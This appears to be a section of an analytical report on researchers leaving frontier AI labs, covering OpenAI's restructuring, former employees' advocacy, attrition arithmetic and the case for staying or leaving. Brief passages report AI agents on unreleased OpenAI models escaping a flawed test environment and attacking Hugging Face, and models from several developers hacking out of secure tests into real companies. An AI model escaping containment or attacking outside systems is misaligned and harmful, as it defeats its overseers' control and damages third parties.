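The effect of an exit depends on what the same people would have done if they had stayed. Before they left OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders were building the most capable language model in the world, and they would probably have gone on to build better ones there. Counting all of Anthropic's progress as a result of their leaving would therefore overstate the effect.

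When a researcher leaves the leading lab for a competitor, her move can even slow progress at the frontier while narrowing the gap between the two labs. Suppose she would have sped up the leading lab by two months over three years, and her replacement speeds it up by one and a half. She joins a competitor that is 12 months behind and speeds it up by five months, because it has more to learn from her. The leading lab then reaches each new level of capability half a month later, but its lead shrinks from 12 months to six and a half. If labs take more risks when a competitor is close, her exit may increase the danger even though the most advanced AI arrives slightly later.

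Career profiles contain none of these numbers. The labs' records would help, because they show who proposed a method, how quickly colleagues adopted it and whether the lab was already working on it. An estimate would also have to account for investment. Without Anthropic, some of the billions that Amazon and Google put into it would have gone into their own models, and the rest might have bought fewer chips.

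The same comparison applies to safety researchers. Leike's team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power, so he could probably do more at Anthropic than if he had stayed. This is less clear for Olah, who was already studying the inner workings of neural networks at OpenAI when he left.

Google DeepMind's non-compete clauses might help measure part of the effect, because they reportedly delay some researchers' moves to competitors but not others'. If a competitor improved at a recruit's specialism soon after she arrived, but not during the months she had to wait, that would be good evidence that she brought something it lacked. The comparison would work best with junior recruits, because labs often give famous researchers more chips and staff when they hire them.

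## What departures change at the lab left behind

An exit holds a lab to account only if four things happen in order. Outsiders learn something new, someone with power over the lab responds, the lab changes its conduct, and the change lasts once public attention has moved on. Even if each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, only one exit in 16 would complete all four.

| Episode | What outsiders learned | Who responded | What changed | Did it last? |
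|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Strength of staff opposition | Google's managers | Contract not renewed, weapons work ruled out | Until 2025 |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Shortage of computing power | OpenAI's leaders | Team dissolved, safety committee created | The committee survives |
| OpenAI's exit contracts, 2024 | Threat to vested shares | OpenAI's managers | Threat withdrawn | Apparently |
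| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Insiders' case for nonprofit control | Two attorneys general | Nonprofit kept control | So far, with gaps |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Strength of staff opposition | Nobody with power over Google | Nothing | – |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Colleagues' fears | Senators | No new legal duty | – |

The effect of the Superalignment departures is the hardest to judge. The team never got the computing power it expected, but OpenAI set up a safety committee in the same month that Leike and Sutskever left. The timing suggests that their departures contributed to that decision, though the dispute over exit contracts was also embarrassing the company at the time.

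The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring is the only case in which the people who responded had legal power over the lab and used it. It is also the case in which former staff did the most after leaving.

### Former staff and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states can enforce its charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

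In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares instead and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and on 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge to accept a brief in the case. In it they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them called Sam Altman a "person of low integrity".

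The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief, saying it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal questions she then had to settle. The setback was more procedural than substantive, because courts normally take facts from witnesses and documents. But it meant that the former employees' recollections of what OpenAI had promised them did not count in the case at that stage.

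They had more success with the attorneys general. On 9 April, more than 50 Californian charities and community groups sent a letter objecting to the plan. Later that month, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) asked both attorneys general to stop it. The signers included Nobel laureates, law professors and ten people who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2017 and 2024, though Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees.

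Hedley and colleagues based their argument on the wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way of doing that. The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to this purpose. The plan would have handed control to the directors of a public benefit corporation, whom only shareholders can sue. Hedley and colleagues concluded that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. The signers compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

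OpenAI's main defence was that it had to compete. It had told a court that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff, because every major competitor could offer ordinary shares. This argument is serious because a lab that cannot raise billions of dollars cannot build AGI and may have little influence over how others build it. Hedley and colleagues replied that OpenAI's success helps humanity only if OpenAI is more careful than the companies it beats. They argued that it was not more careful, citing the computing power it had promised the Superalignment team, its exit contracts and its rushed safety tests.

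Information from a departure can matter long after the news coverage ends. Leike's complaint about computing power did not get his team more chips, but a year later it was part of a legal argument made to officials who could block a restructuring.

### The reversal and the final terms

On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman and OpenAI had "backed down" after objections from regulators, safety advocates and competitors. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. It also accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

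The reversal was smaller than it first looked. Investors had wanted an ordinary company with ordinary shares, and they were still going to get one. The finance chief of SoftBank, a Japanese investor that could take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". The nonprofit's power over the company was still unsettled, and the attorneys general negotiated over it until October.

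Hedley and colleagues had listed six safeguards that the original plan put at risk. The table shows what happened to them.

| Safeguard before the restructuring | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Kept, but only for decisions about safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce directors' duty to the mission | Kept for the nonprofit's directors |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Dropped |
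| Most directors are independent | Kept |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Absent, though the nonprofit gets access to the company's technology |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project close to AGI | Kept, as part of the Charter |

Two of the losses concern who gets rich from AGI and who owns it, so someone who joined OpenAI so that everyone would share the benefits lost more in this deal than someone who joined for safety. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until experts verify that AGI exists or 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

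The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the state powers over OpenAI that outsiders did not have before. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year. If the two sides disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

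The safety terms mostly preserve protections that already existed. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the California Department of Justice records that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, before the former employees' brief and letter. Preserving that authority is still an achievement if the committee would otherwise have lost it.

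The nonprofit's control of OpenAI also has gaps. It depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's own board may decide to give up. At least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* counted exactly two in the autumn of 2026, the minimum required. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

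Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and the staff forced his return. The nonprofit had the formal power to choose the company's leaders then too, so Weissman's objection is stronger than the legal terms alone suggest.

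### How much the former staff contributed

The attorneys general did not need former employees to tell them about the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the brief, in response to news reports. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his investigation had taken a year and a half, so it began in the spring of 2024. Jennings also hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. Musk was suing and competitors were objecting. Any of these pressures might have been enough to make OpenAI reconsider.

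The former staff's influence is easier to see in the details. In May 2025 their group proposed that the nonprofit be able to dismiss the company's directors, and that the company's certificate of incorporation put the mission first. OpenAI's letter to Bonta that month included the power to dismiss directors, and the October terms put the mission first in matters of safety and security. The two states' lawyers might have asked for both provisions without the group's proposals.

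Former employees were also harder to dismiss than the other critics. OpenAI said that Musk wanted to damage a competitor, but it could not easily say that about people who had helped build the company, some of whom had left years earlier. They probably did little to bring the attorneys general into the dispute, but they made nonprofit control harder to abandon quietly and may have improved the terms. Although they contributed only modestly to a large result, most employees who leave achieve less.

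### The Musk trial and California's lawsuit

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the central questions were whether Musk's early exchanges with Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Altman and OpenAI denied promising that the company would remain a nonprofit.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for AGI, told the jury that the company's mission had attracted her and that it had moved from research towards products while she was there. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it offered its members other jobs, but she found none that let her continue the work, so she left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI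 products need a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether she was right. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept its mission.

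Six months later, in November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

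Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for a breach of his 2025 agreement with OpenAI. But the attack exposes a limit of that agreement. The safety committee's most concrete power is to stop a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and if Bonta is right, that oversight failed. The new structure was still in place after a year, but it is much less certain that it made OpenAI more careful.

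### How a lab loses its critics

The former employees who signed the letter could speak freely because they had left, but leaving also meant that none of them could object at a staff meeting when OpenAI set up its tests in 2026. If people who worry about safety leave faster than their colleagues, the lab gradually loses its internal critics, as Hirschman feared.

When concerned researchers leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, their share of the staff can shrink quickly. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 300 are concerned about its direction. Each year 25% of the concerned researchers leave, compared with 10% of the others. With no hiring, 225 concerned researchers and 630 others remain after one year, so the concerned share falls from 30% to 26%. It falls to 23% after two years and 20% after three.

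Hiring can speed this up or reverse it. The table shows the same lab after one year under different hiring policies.

| Hiring during the year | New recruits | Concerned share of recruits | Concerned researchers at the end | Concerned share of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 225 of 855 | 26% |
| Replace everyone who left | 145 | 30% | 269 of 1,000 | 27% |
| Replace everyone who left | 145 | 52% | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
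| Double the size of the lab | 1,145 | 33% | 603 of 2,000 | 30% |
| Double the size of the lab | 1,145 | 10% | 340 of 2,000 | 17% |

A lab of constant size can keep concerned people at about 30% of its staff only if they make up more than half of its recruits. If they make up 30% of recruits, their share of the staff eventually falls to about 15%.

A lab that doubles in a year needs only 33% of its recruits to be concerned about the issue to keep the concerned share of its staff steady, because recruits outnumber the people who stayed. If it hires mainly people who care little about the issue, that share drops to 17% in one year. Departures contribute little to the drop, and the number of concerned researchers actually rises from 300 to 340. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled each year since 2022, so its hiring has probably affected the balance of opinion there more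 than its well-known resignations have.

Nobody has published the rates at which concerned staff and staff overall leave. The nearest evidence is from OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 47% of AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Roughly 21% of all its technical staff left during 2025. The figures cover different years, and the first describes a small group during a crisis. They are consistent with concerned staff leaving at twice the normal rate, but they hardly prove it.

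Headcounts also don't show how much influence each critic had. Ilya Sutskever was one person among 770, but the Superalignment team lost its most powerful advocate when he stopped coming to work. Hiring a hundred safety researchers with no access to senior managers would not have replaced his influence.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a general version of this process in *The People Make the Place* (1987). He argued that an organisation's character comes from the people in it, and that three forces make those people more alike. People apply to organisations that suit them (attraction), organisations choose applicants who fit (selection), and employees leave if they turn out not to fit (attrition). He warned that an organisation whose members are too similar may fail to adapt when its circumstances change.

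Schneider's theory predicts that the lab in the example will tend to recruit fewer concerned people, although it would need more of them to offset its departures. A lab with a reputation for neglecting safety gets fewer applications from people who care about it, and its remaining managers are less likely to hire them. The same forces fill a lab known for caution with people who already believe that AI could be catastrophic. Such a lab may be good at noticing danger but miss when its fears are exaggerated, or when it is using them to justify racing ahead.

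### Do safety researchers collect outside the largest lab?

If Schneider's forces are strong, safety researchers should end up at different labs from everyone else. Fletcher and Khan think this has already happened. They mapped relationships such as employment, collaboration and investment among about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations, and concluded that people interested in safety tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while commercially minded people stay or come back. In their view, this "systematically concentrates safety research capability" outside OpenAI, the largest lab, so the researchers' findings will have little direct effect on its models.

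Some famous moves fit the pattern, including those of Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike. But a map of 60 leaders cannot show where hundreds of ordinary safety researchers work. It also overrepresents people who move, since someone who stays at OpenAI for eight years studying safety creates no link between companies.

A bigger problem is that Fletcher and Khan do not explain how they decided who was interested in safety and who was commercially minded. They count Mira Murati among the leavers closest to the cautious side of OpenAI, although insiders said she took part in the decisions to refuse the Superalignment team more chips. They also describe the founders of Thinking Machines as the people who knew best how to refine GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main products, which makes that company an odd example of safety research leaving OpenAI. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic and was at Thinking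 Machines about six months later. Lilian Weng, who had run OpenAI's safety systems, was reportedly returning to OpenAI in 2026.

Fletcher and Khan also suggest that labs become more alike as the same few people move between them, adopting similar designs, tests and ways of talking about safety. This seems to conflict with the idea that safety researchers are gathering in one place. Both could be true if labs copy each other's methods but differ in how much they are willing to spend on them.

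Their prediction about OpenAI's models is the least convincing part. OpenAI can read the safety research that Anthropic publishes, just as Anthropic could read OpenAI's scaling laws, and labs have copied each other's safety policies. But someone at OpenAI still has to argue for using a published method when it delays a product. If safety researchers are leaving OpenAI, losing people who would make that argument probably hurts the company more than losing their research.

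A better test would track the share of safety researchers at each lab over several years and compare how often they leave with how often their colleagues do. Job titles are too vague to identify safety researchers, but the author lists and affiliations on published safety papers would be a start. They would miss unpublished work, a serious omission at labs that have restricted publishing.

### The argument over staying or leaving

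A researcher who has lost confidence in her lab has to guess what would happen if she stayed. People who favour staying usually argue first that she would have more influence there. An employee hears about plans before they are final and can persuade a colleague over lunch, which a former employee cannot do. She can also still leave later, but may find it hard to return if she resigns in public as a critic.

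How much good a safety researcher does by staying depends on who would replace her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she challenges five risky decisions a year and wins one challenge in ten. Her replacement would be equally persuasive but challenge only two. By staying for two more years, she changes 0.6 more decisions than her replacement would. If a public resignation has a one in 16 chance of bringing about a lasting change, leaving does more good only if that change is worth at least about ten ordinary decisions. A new legal duty for every lab could be worth that much, but an apology from the chief executive would not be.

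The calculation also shows that a researcher whose skills are easy to replace may be hard to replace as a critic. A large lab can find someone else to run the same experiments, but if managers choose someone who causes less trouble, the lab keeps its research output and loses the objections. If a researcher builds more capable models and never objects to anything, her replacement would do much the same work, so she gives up no influence by leaving, but her departure also changes little at the lab.

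People are poor judges of their own influence, however. An employee with valuable unvested shares has a strong financial motive to believe that she is doing good by staying, and there will always be another important decision to stay for. Kokotajlo later regretted waiting. She can protect against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the lab dropping a particular commitment, and showing the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company.

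Some people think it is wrong to take part in something dangerous or unjust even if a replacement would do the same job. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind because he could not stay in good conscience after its agreement with the Pentagon, and that is a good reason whether or not Google changed its policy. A safety team can also make a lab look more careful than it is. If managers cite the team to regulators but ignore its requests for chips, its members are helping to mislead people.

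Safety researchers who stay reply that a lab with no safety staff would be worse, and that they can still speak openly about its failings. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, publicly supported Coxon in September 2026 and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Marks wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out" of secure tests and into real companies, as Nolan reported. Readers of these posts would have little reason to think that the presence of safety researchers at Anthropic meant the problem was under control.

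Neither those who stay nor those who leave are clearly more credible. People who stay have current information, but they also have a job and shares to protect, so they are most believable when they say something their employer didn't want said. People who leave are freer to speak, but what they know about a lab's models is soon out of date, though their knowledge of its old promises stays useful much longer. Page Hedley, the first signer of the letter to the attorneys general, had left OpenAI in 2018, but this hardly mattered because the dispute was about the charity's purpose.

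Staff objections have sometimes worked. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven got the contract dropped, and most of them never resigned. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' attacks. Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among researchers, including the staff statement in July, though the attacks alone were probably reason enough. OpenAI was training a more powerful model by the end of August, so the effect was brief, at least at OpenAI.

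It is hard to find a case in which one employee's objection changed a major decision at a frontier lab. Such objections may rarely succeed, or outsiders may seldom hear about the ones that do. A manager who drops a risky plan after a private conversation has no reason to announce it, and the employee who objected has no reason to resign. Resignation letters describe the arguments that the writers lost, so anyone who judges internal objection by those letters will underestimate how often it works.

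Whether staying is worthwhile also depends on how the lab treats people who disagree. Hubinger and Marks could contradict their employer's optimistic public tone and keep working there. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, critics who stay at OpenAI will tend to keep quiet, so staying has little advantage over leaving.
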